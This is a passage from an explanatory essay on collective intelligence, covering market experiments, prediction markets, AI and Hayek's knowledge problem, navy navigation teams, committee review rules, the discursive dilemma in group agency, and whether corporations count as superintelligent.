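Gjerstad and Shachat add that prices do not settle down with random programs, even in Gode and Sunder's own kind of market. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with programs that learned from past bids how likely others were to accept an offer, so a modest amount of learning is enough to make prices about as stable as they are with people.

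Hayek's argument depends on people learning from prices how scarce things are. A tin user would learn very little from a price that jumped about as it does among random traders. The 1993 experiment shows that sacks can end up with the right people without clever traders, but not that prices carry reliable information without traders who learn.

The result is also sensitive to the setting. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and found that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* found that, in a series of connected markets, random programs did significantly worse than people usually do. An economy is much more like a series of connected markets than a single auction for identical sacks.

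### Prediction markets

Forecasts allow a stricter test. In a prediction market, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so one can read a price of 63 cents as a 63% chance. Someone who has better information has a reason to trade, and their trades move the price towards their own estimate.

In *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. However, a poll measures opinion on the day and is not a forecast. In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* (2008), Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien adjusted the polls for the way leads usually shrink before an election, and found that the adjusted polls were more accurate than the market.

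Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or state probabilities directly on 261 geopolitical questions. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and made the combined forecast more extreme. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that, in the same forecasting project, teams of the best forecasters from earlier rounds did 15 to 30% better than prediction markets. This isn't quite the strict test, because these were teams rather than single traders, but it suggests that a market can be less accurate than a few carefully chosen people.

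Much larger markets have since appeared. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with over two billion dollars in trades. About 93% of the markets on the exchange PredictIt predicted the right outcome, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges listed different questions, so the percentages are not a reliable ranking. More tellingly, prices for the same event differed between exchanges, and opportunities to profit from these differences peaked in the last two weeks. Hayek assumed that local prices would differ only by the cost of transport, which is almost zero for an electronic contract.

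Prediction markets therefore combine scattered knowledge, usually better than a plain average does, but they have no clear advantage over good statistical methods applied to the same kind of crowd.

### Rivers and soap films

Even a market that worked perfectly might not be intelligent. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape whose area no small change can reduce, though that shape may be hard for mathematicians to calculate. Water flows from a mountain to the sea without a map. An observer can describe the film and the river as solving problems, but nobody thinks either is intelligent. The random traders make this comparison hard to dismiss, because they have little or no insight into their market.

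Unlike a soap film, which always reduces the same quantity, a market has a best outcome that depends on the people who take part. If the buyer who valued a sack at 4 has a bad harvest and now values it at 12, the best outcome changes, and the same auction rules will tend to get a sack to him. The rules also work for tin, roof tiles and space on a ship. This flexibility is part of intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, though their definition requires success in far more kinds of environment.

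Markets can also escape a poor arrangement through resale. Soap films between two glass plates with pegs form networks that connect the pegs, but they don't always find the shortest network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried this at home and reported in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that with more than a few pegs, the films often got stuck in a worse arrangement. The disorderly grain market was also heading for a worse arrangement, but before the third trade, the buyer who values a sack at 6 could resell his for 6.50 to the buyer who values one at 8. Both would benefit, since the only other sack on offer to her costs at least 7, and the total gain would be 10 instead of 9. Sunder notes that resale undoes this kind of mistake, although experiments usually forbid it.

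This reply does distinguish markets from soap films, but largely because of what people do in markets. Someone had to notice that the resale was worthwhile, just as someone has to invent a substitute when tin gets scarce. Without people, the market's rules are more like a thermostat with many dials, which regulates toward whatever goal its users set. The market as a whole, including its people, does allocate goods better than any one of them could, so it is fair to call it intelligent in the performance sense, though only in the single, broad field of allocation.

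### What markets do badly

The auction in the grain example reflects only the gains of those who trade. Suppose each sack delivered causes smoke that does 6 worth of harm to people living near the port. Two trades still take place, with a total gain of 10 and harm of 12, leaving people as a whole worse off by 2. If only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 had traded, people would have been better off by 1. A tax of 6 per trade would stop the second trade and keep the first. But somebody would have to find out that the harm is 6, because market prices don't include what the people near the port know about the smoke.

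Markets can also misprice an asset when everybody knows what it is worth. In a standard laboratory experiment, which Ladley describes, people trade an asset that pays a dividend each period and has a fixed value at the end. If it pays 10 on average for ten periods and is then worthless, it is worth 100 at the start, 90 after the first payment and 10 before the last. Prices frequently rise above this value in the early periods and then crash below it. John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced the pattern with nearly random programs that anchored their bids on earlier prices. So the same kind of simple trader that does well with sacks of grain can produce a bubble when the value of the good depends on the future.

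Another limit is mathematical. The grain market has one good, but in an economy the price of tin affects the demand for aluminium, which affects the demand for electricity, so all the prices have to be right at once. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices exist under certain assumptions, but not that an economy will reach them. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described economies with only three goods in which raising the price of whatever is short and lowering the price of whatever is left over makes prices cycle forever. Lange's planning board was supposed to set prices by this same procedure.

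Finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that, in games where each player's best move depends on what the others do, finding a stable combination of strategies is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Other researchers extended the result to market prices. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, a proposal for AI systems built around internal markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) point out that computing the equilibrium is often intractable. They add that simple price adjustment does work when all goods are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one increases demand for the others.

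If no computer can find these prices in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how a real economy could, since it is also a physical process with a limited number of steps. This counts equally against the view that markets solve the whole problem and against Lange's hope of an answer in less than a second. But the proofs concern the worst case, and prices in actual economies may be easier to find. Robert Axtell argued in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005) that people in real markets instead trade in small groups, at different prices, until no further trade would help. This takes far fewer steps, but the result depends on who meets whom, as it did in the disorderly grain market. That would not have troubled Hayek much, because he thought economists judged markets by a misleading standard of perfection.

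Finally, a market has no consistent set of aims. The "value" of a sack in the example is what a buyer is willing and able to pay, and the buyer who would pay 4 may be the hungriest. If someone gave him money, he might offer 12, and a different outcome would count as best although nobody's hunger had changed. Even with incomes fixed, the buyers as a group need not behave like one rational person. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed in the 1970s that consumers who are each perfectly consistent can together have almost any pattern of demand.

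### Whether AI can gather what Hayek thought was scattered

Hayek's case against central planning assumes that local knowledge can't be passed to a central planner and that no single mind could process it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both assumptions. Software can learn an expert's habits from transcripts and recordings, and can use a shop's sales data to predict what its customers will buy. A company can then copy this knowledge to headquarters at almost no cost, and AI systems there can process far more of it than any manager could.

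Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for instance a café chain with two branches. All of them can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the tastes of a neighbourhood. They later bargain over the proceeds, and whoever owns a branch bargains from a stronger position. Two numbers matter most. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager who works alone can realise a share α of the uncoordinated value. In the part of a manager's incentives that depends on ownership, the weight is λ/6 if headquarters owns the branches and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive if

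λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' incentive is always at least as strong when it owns the branches, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable for the condition to hold.

In the model, Hayek's case is the one where managers cannot pass on their knowledge. A branch is then useless to headquarters without its manager, and local ownership is always better. Once AI can copy the knowledge, the condition above applies again. A second version of the model limits how many branches headquarters can process. With a hundred branches and α again at a fifth, headquarters needs a λ above 6 if it can process only twenty branches, and above 1.2 if it can process all of them.

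Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987 and later ordered their stock automatically. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. These trends fit the theory, but they began long before modern AI, and growing concentration can have other causes. The planning also happens inside companies that still buy supplies at market prices and compete with other companies. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to plan with, as Mises originally argued.

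Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name some opposing forces. AI still has trouble with rare situations on which little data exists, signals take time to travel, and laws or popular preference may keep people in charge. They expect the first to weaken as AI improves.

Another difficulty, which their model largely leaves out, is that people may have reasons not to reveal what they know. Sunder cites a 1972 result by Leonid Hurwicz that people can gain by misreporting their demand to whoever sets the prices. A buyer who values a sack at 10 will say 7 if she expects a planner to charge her according to her answer. A central AI could instead estimate her value from her past purchases, and this might work well for bread or coffee. But those purchases were made at market prices, and records of them are least useful when something new happens, which is when Hayek thought economic problems arise. The economy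 would also keep changing as companies used AI themselves, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that the machines add to the contingencies anyone has to consider.

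## Institutions as problem solvers and as agents

In a market, each person can look at the price and decide alone what to do. Many other tasks need people to do particular things in a particular order, and institutions assign these steps to roles. Charles Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) describes an example. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 200,000. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics used these to calculate starting values, and sixty to eighty assistants, most of whom could only add and subtract, filled in the tables.

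A table of squares shows how this can work. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each of these differences is 2 more than the one before. Someone who can't multiply can continue the list by adding 2 to 9 to get 11, then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. With logarithms the differences never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch of the table, taking differences of the differences a few times gives numbers that are close enough to constant. Babbage reports that the assistants who knew only addition and subtraction usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

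No one person had to both understand logarithms and do all the adding. Printed tables also outlast the people who make them, and a ship's officer could use them to look up a logarithm without knowing how to calculate it.

### Navigation by a team

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied how US Navy crews bring large ships into port. He treats the whole navigation team and its instruments as one system that computes the ship's position. Observers on the two sides of the ship sight landmarks through telescopes and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. A recorder writes down the bearings, and a plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported bearing. The ship must be on every line, so it is where they cross. The team repeats this every few minutes.

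An observer only has to read three digits from a scale, without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter can work without seeing the landmarks. Both depend on the chart, which contains the work of surveyors who may have died long ago. Hutchins argues that accumulating knowledge in such tools is itself a cognitive process, and that a person with a tool has radically different abilities from the same person without it. Someone who doubts that a chart takes part in any thinking can still accept that it changes what the crew can do, since they would soon be lost without it.

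Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report surprisingly high error rates on the ships they observed, but the teams themselves caught and corrected virtually all the errors. Much of this success is due to how the work is organised. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the plotter always draws three. If an observer reads 35 degrees as 45, the line for a landmark one nautical mile away will miss the ship by about 320 metres. Two lines would still cross, but in the wrong place. Three accurate lines form a small triangle, and the mistake makes it visibly larger. The plotter can't tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, but he knows to ask for the bearings again.

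Career progression also helps the team catch errors, because newcomers start by reading bearings and later move on to recording and plotting. Whoever receives a number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and knows how it can go wrong. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and does none of the calculations. If he helped with them, the team might make fewer errors but would catch fewer of those it made. Heavy workloads tire people, who then make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for catching other people's.

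In one incident, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it should go to be back at four. The novice marked a spot on the chart four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw this and pointed out that a ship that went that far could not be back by four. If the ship was an hour from the harbour at noon, for instance, it had three hours to spare and could sail west for an hour and a half before turning round. The correction prevented a mistake and taught the novice and anyone else within earshot. Seifert and Hutchins stress that a team must constantly train people this way while it works, because its experienced members keep leaving and have to be replaced.

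These findings come from watching crews at work, not from an experiment, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors each feature catches. They are consistent with crews passing the strict test, in which a group must beat its best member, but only under some conditions. On the open sea, one person usually navigates alone. The ship needs a team only when the work is more than any one person could do in time, which can happen near land.

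Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, makes the stronger claim that an organisation discovered a solution before any of its members did. A crew had lost an essential navigation instrument and had to replace it with mental arithmetic. After some chaos, the crew settled into a new way of dividing the work, of the sort one might hope a designer would think of. They thought out some parts of it, but the division of the mental labour arose without anyone planning it, as each person adjusted to the tasks that reached him. It seems safer to say only that the crew had a good solution before anyone recognised it as one. Whether that counts as a discovery by the organisation depends on whether an organisation can discover things at all.

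### The same reviewers under different rules

Asking for a bearing again causes a delay of a few seconds, but other checks do more harm because they also stop things that should go ahead. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) start from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. They compare a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with what they call a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve it.

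Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones pass. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of good projects pass and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad ones do.

Which rule is better depends on what is at stake. The table assumes a hundred projects, half of them good, and a profit of one million dollars on each good project that passes. It also includes a committee of three that decides by majority.

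| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net gain if a bad project loses $1 million | Net gain if a bad project loses $0.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 40 | 15 | $25 million | $32.5 million |
| Both of two must approve | 32 | 4.5 | $27.5 million | $29.75 million |
| Either of two suffices | 48 | 25.5 | $22.5 million | $35.25 million |
| Two of three must approve | 44.8 | 10.8 | $34 million | $39.4 million |

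The stricter of the two-person rules does better when bad projects are costly, and the laxer one does better when they cost little. A single reviewer's result is always exactly halfway between the two. The people and their abilities are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the rules and the number of reviewers each uses.

The committee does best in both columns, but it needs more reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, take account of the cost of reviews and work out the best committee size and level of agreement to require. In the example, the two-person hierarchy needs about 155 reviews if the second reviewer reads only what the first has approved. The committee needs about 237 if its third member reads only the projects on which the other two disagree. When a bad project loses a million dollars, the 82 extra reviews bring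 in another 6.5 million dollars, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than about 79,000 dollars.

All of these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones pass under every rule, and the company gains nothing by paying for the second review. In academic publishing, each journal may be strict, but authors can send a rejected paper to another one, which makes the system as a whole a polyarchy. If every journal accepts 30% of bad papers, a bad paper sent to three of them has a 66% chance of getting into one.

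Courts keep the people who argue a case separate from the people who decide it. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) relates this to research on reasoning that finds people gather evidence selectively for their own claims but are good at spotting weaknesses in other people's. A trial uses both tendencies. Each side has a reason to bring up every fact that helps it, which partly solves the problem in the hidden-profile experiments, where decisive facts never came up. The paper adds that engineers usually design for the expected case, whereas a legal system is built around the exceptional one, in which somebody complains. Courts can therefore deal with situations that nobody foresaw when writing the law, but only if the person who was wronged can afford to bring a case.

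### Organisations that learn too fast

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) models how good rules and records can still preserve a mistake. In its computer simulation, reality consists of thirty statements, each true or false. Each of the organisation's fifty members starts with right beliefs about some statements, wrong beliefs about others, and no opinion about the rest. The organisation also has a "code", which represents its manuals, procedures and customs and starts out blank.

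In each round, a member who disagrees with the code on some point adopts the code's view with a fixed probability. At the same time, the code moves towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the code is. Nobody checks a belief against reality, so the organisation can only sort and spread the beliefs its members brought with them. Learning stops when everybody agrees.

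March found that the organisation ended up knowing more if its members were slow to adopt the code. Suppose only a few captains of a shipping company know that a certain harbour silts up in spring, and the manual wrongly calls it safe all year. If every captain adopts the manual at once, nobody still believes the harbour silts up, and the error becomes permanent. If those few captains hold on to their view, the company can still use it to correct the manual later. The organisation learned most when members adopted the code slowly and the code was quickly updated from what members knew.

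Some turnover also helped when members adopted the code quickly. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was missing from the code. Turnover mattered even more when reality changed. Without it, everyone came to agree with an increasingly outdated code, and nobody was left to improve it.

March's organisation never gets quick, clear feedback, so his result is most relevant where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as with a company's strategy or a theory in an immature science. The navy crews correct their novices immediately and still do well. The plotter's triangle shows them within minutes whether a bearing is wrong, so they lose little by making everyone follow the same procedure.

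Other simulations have produced similar results. Hutchins modelled communities of simple neural networks and found, to his surprise, that more communication is not always better. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites formal models in which more communication can make a group agree too early. However, when Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-examined a well-known model of this kind for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), they found that the effect appears only under a narrow range of conditions, when the problem is especially hard. All of this evidence comes from models, so it gives a company reason to be careful about how fast it trains people to think alike, but it can't be used to set a specific limit.

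### What makes a group an agent

A navigation team solves a difficult problem, but it does not choose where the ship goes. To count as an agent, a group needs aims of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of such groups in *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which play the role of beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the role of goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three conditions. In a group agent, these states belong to the group as an organised whole.

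These conditions don't require consciousness or emotions. But an agent's beliefs must fit together well enough to guide its actions, and this is surprisingly hard for a group.

### Three judges and a contract

A merchant sues a shipper for failing to deliver a cargo of grain. By law, the shipper must pay if there was a valid contract (P) and the shipper broke it (Q). The three judges hearing the case disagree.

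| | P: valid contract | Q: shipper broke it | P and Q: shipper must pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract and that the shipper broke it, while denying that both are true. This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and it grew out of a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts in the 1980s.

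A different voting threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the court uses any rule that depends only on how many judges accept a statement and treats every statement alike. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the court must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, and has to take a position on everything, it rejects P and rejects Q. But rejecting the third statement means holding that P and Q are both true, so the court contradicts itself again. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

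So the court has to give something up. It could leave some questions open, for example by insisting on unanimity, but then it could not decide this case. It could let Judge A decide everything. Or it could stop treating every statement alike. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on P and on Q, and it follows by logic that the shipper must pay. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether he must pay, and he goes free. The outcome depends on the procedure, even though the judges' opinions are the same in both cases.

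List points out that, in extreme cases, a group using a premise-based procedure can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the shipper must pay only if three conditions hold, and each judge thinks that a different one fails. Each condition then gets two votes out of three, so the court orders him to pay, although all three judges believe that he owes nothing.

How often this happens depends on how much people disagree. If three judges decided P and Q by tossing coins, majority voting would produce the contradiction in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9%. With a very large number of such judges, the figure approaches 25%. Real judges agree far more often than chance would predict, so the true figures are probably lower. But the problem has many chances to arise in a group that makes many connected decisions.

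The questions don't have to come up on the same day. Say the grain company with forty ships has 20 million dollars to spend. Its three directors vote in March to buy ships for 20 million, in June not to borrow, and in September to pay shareholders 20 million. Each proposal passes two to one with a different director opposed, so each director's votes are consistent. But the company can't do all three. If it always follows its latest majority, it will break an earlier promise. To behave like one agent, it needs a way to notice and settle the conflict, such as a chair who refuses to put the September motion to a vote until the board has withdrawn one of the others. The company might then stick to a policy that most of its directors oppose.

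### Firms, states, science and markets

List argues that we have a provisional reason to think certain organised groups really are agents, because we can't make sense of what they do without treating them as agents. The argument assumes that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street aren't group agents, and neither are workers who merely go on strike together, because each person's own aims explain what happens.

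A firm is the easiest case. The grain company's accounts and forecasts serve as beliefs, its budget and board resolutions serve as goals, and it acts by signing contracts and sending out ships. Economists routinely model a firm as if it were one person maximising profit, and List suggests that a firm may fit this description better than any human being. However, Richard Cyert and March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms often handle conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time, so that the sales department gets its way one month and finance the next. Such a firm still meets the conditions, but less fully than one that resolves its conflicts.

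A state also has goals and official positions, and acts through its officials, but it is much more likely than a firm to work against itself. The US Surgeon General warned in 1964 that smoking causes cancer, yet the federal government kept supporting tobacco prices until 2004. Some of this division is deliberate. Boer and Sileno explain the separation of powers as a way to stop those who give orders from also interpreting the law, since they could interpret it to suit themselves. A state with independent courts may therefore be better than a dictatorship partly because it is a less unified agent.

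The premise that we need to treat states as agents can also be disputed. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained the Cuban missile crisis first by treating each government as a single rational actor, then as a collection of organisations that follow routines, and finally as a group of officials bargaining among themselves. Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba in the same layout that they used at home and at first did little to hide them from the air. This is hard to explain as the choice of a single actor trying to keep a secret, but it is what one would expect from an organisation following its manual. It seems reasonable to treat states as agents when they declare war or sign treaties, but less so for much of what else they do.

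Science solves problems at least as impressively as any firm. Törnberg calls it perhaps humanity's greatest achievement in institutional design, because it turns the work of fallible individuals into reliable collective knowledge. But science as a whole has no board that adopts a view and acts on it. When people say that science accepts the theory of evolution, they mean that nearly all the relevant scientists do. Two journals can publish opposite conclusions, and nobody has to resolve the conflict before work continues. Leaving such conflicts open is often useful. Törnberg summarises research on the division of scientific labour that finds benefits in pursuing rival approaches. A unified agent would have to choose which approaches to back and might drop the one that later turned out to be right. Universities, laboratories and academies can be group agents, but science itself fails the condition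 about goals and probably the one about beliefs.

A market is more clearly not an agent, because even if the price of tin counts as a belief about how scarce tin is, only the buyers and sellers have goals. The company that runs a stock exchange is a group agent, but that doesn't make the market on that exchange an agent.

### Group agents compared with AI

None of the three conditions concerns what an agent is made of. List therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. People and animals have biological hardware, robots have electronic hardware, and a firm's hardware is the people in it. Firms and AI systems both have to combine information from several sources and keep the result reasonably consistent.

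The tests for the two are also similar. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an observer can tell its written answers from a person's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's test applies equally well to a chess computer and a shipping company. List considers passing such a test good evidence of agency, but holds that something is an agent only if it actually meets the three conditions.

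Groups differ from AI systems in how they depend on people. A group can't act unless some of its members do, and its members' attitudes, together with its rules, completely determine its own. An AI system's designers influence it, but once it is running it may need little or no human input. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's views are not simply its members' views added up, even though they depend entirely on them. This matters only for groups, because nobody would think that an AI system's outputs are its designers' opinions added up.

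List uses the parallel to argue that when a firm or an AI system causes harm, we may not be able to fairly assign all the blame to individuals. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that the moral requirement is too onerous given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check the quality of AI. Both positions on regulation are compatible with the view that firms and AI systems are agents in the minimal sense.

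### Whether only people think and choose

Many people find talk of group agents misleading because, in their view, only individuals think and choose. Mises, who started the debate about socialist planning, wrote in *Human Action* (1949), "The hangman, not the state, executes a criminal." He added that the execution counts as an act of the state because of the meaning the people involved attach to it. On this view, "the company wants higher profits" is shorthand for saying that its managers, directors or shareholders want them.

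The discursive dilemma shows that a statement about a group's view is not always simple shorthand for its members' views. When a court orders a shipper to pay although all three judges think he owes nothing, "the court holds that he must pay" does not describe what any judge believes about the debt. The statement is still true, and the shipper has good reason to act on it.

An individualist can reply that the shorthand still stands for facts about individuals, just more of them than it seemed to: the judges voted on three conditions, they had all agreed to follow a certain procedure, and the bailiffs are willing to enforce the result. Kirk Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) defends a detailed account of this kind, analysing what institutions do in terms of what their members do in their roles. List and Pettit could accept nearly all of these facts, since they agree that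 the members' attitudes and the rules determine the group's attitudes. They deny only that one can infer the group's view on a question from the members' views on that same question.

People still disagree about whether an explanation loses anything by leaving out the group. A lawyer who knows a court's past rulings can often predict the next one without knowing anything about the judges, and her prediction may still hold after all of them have retired. A full account of each judge's thoughts would be much longer and could easily hide this pattern. This is good evidence that it is useful to describe the court as an agent, but by itself it is weaker evidence that the court really is one, because a system can look cleverer from outside than it is. In one market, programs bid at random, yet the results looked like the work of shrewd traders. Stronger evidence would be something inside the group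 that keeps its commitments consistent, such as the chair who won't allow the September vote. Some groups have this and others don't, so research can partly answer the question. Individualists are right that people do all the work, but it doesn't follow that the group has no aims, since a person can have aims although no single brain cell does.

The dispute has practical consequences. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and killed almost two hundred people. List recounts that an inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but that no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. He and Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, as well as anyone who carried out, authorised or designed its procedures. British law has since moved in this direction. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide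 Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death. A substantial part of the failure must lie in how senior managers ran or organised those activities, so the organisation's guilt still depends partly on what individuals did.

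## Whether firms and economies are already superintelligent

A company can have its own aims without being cleverer than the people who run it. But some writers think companies, markets and states are already superintelligent. Whether they are right depends partly on what kind of superintelligence they mean. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's three forms

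A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares these three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

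Corporations don't think at superhuman speed. In *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018), Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains that a corporation can do far more work in a year than any one person, but can't finish a single step of reasoning faster than the people who do the reasoning. The article on corporations by AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else would, and *Superintelligence 5* points out that the company had to work out its own contribution, such as procedures and training, months or years earlier.

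Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info cites their ability to design every part of a smartphone and to sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom's definition requires a system to vastly outperform every current one, so no existing firm or economy can qualify. He does remark that humanity may already be approaching superintelligence if compared with humanity during the last ice age.

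The main disagreement is over the quality of a collective's thinking. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a higher level. Nobody can run that experiment, but other cases offer some evidence.

### Weyl's case that superintelligence is already here

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he called it "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things that people can't do alone. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025) includes markets among his examples.

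Weyl cares more about whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic than about whether it can complete a task the way a human would. His model is James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their environment form a single self-regulating system. He also points to kaizen, a method that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. They told assembly workers how their step fitted into the rest of production, and the workers found ways to improve it. Since no worker can learn everything about how a car is made, the company has to guess what each one most needs to know.

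Such systems depend on what Weyl calls common knowledge, which people have when they all know something, know that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but they act on it only after a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks censorship in China and divisive social media in the West are eroding common knowledge. His counterexample is Taiwan, where the government has used a tool called Polis to show people which opinions they share with their opponents.

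The fact that institutions can do things individuals can't is weak evidence of superintelligence, because two people can also carry a piano that neither could carry alone. Self-regulation is weak evidence too, since a sleeping body regulates its temperature and blood sugar very well without being superintelligent. Weyl describes something real and important about institutions, but he uses "superintelligence" to describe how a system works. Bostrom uses it to describe how well a system performs, so both could be right about the same company.

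### Why many minds may not add up to a better one

In his essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences* for the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, judges corporations by their performance. He thinks they are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, but at little else. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than choose its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky believes that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

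Miles uses a simple model to show how little numbers can add. Suppose each person proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group always picks the best. The standard formula for the largest of several random values gives these averages:

| People in the group | Average quality of the best idea |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
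| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles reports lower figures from his own simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. With either set of figures, each further gain takes a much larger increase in the number of people. In the table, going from one person to a thousand adds 65 points, and going from a thousand to all of humanity adds only about as much again.

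Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the group can tell which idea is best. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator thought was a mistake but that more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have chosen that move, even if an employee had suggested it. In a large firm, the suggestion might not reach the people who decide. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats corporations as AI built out of people, observes that corporations pass information down their hierarchies well but up them badly.

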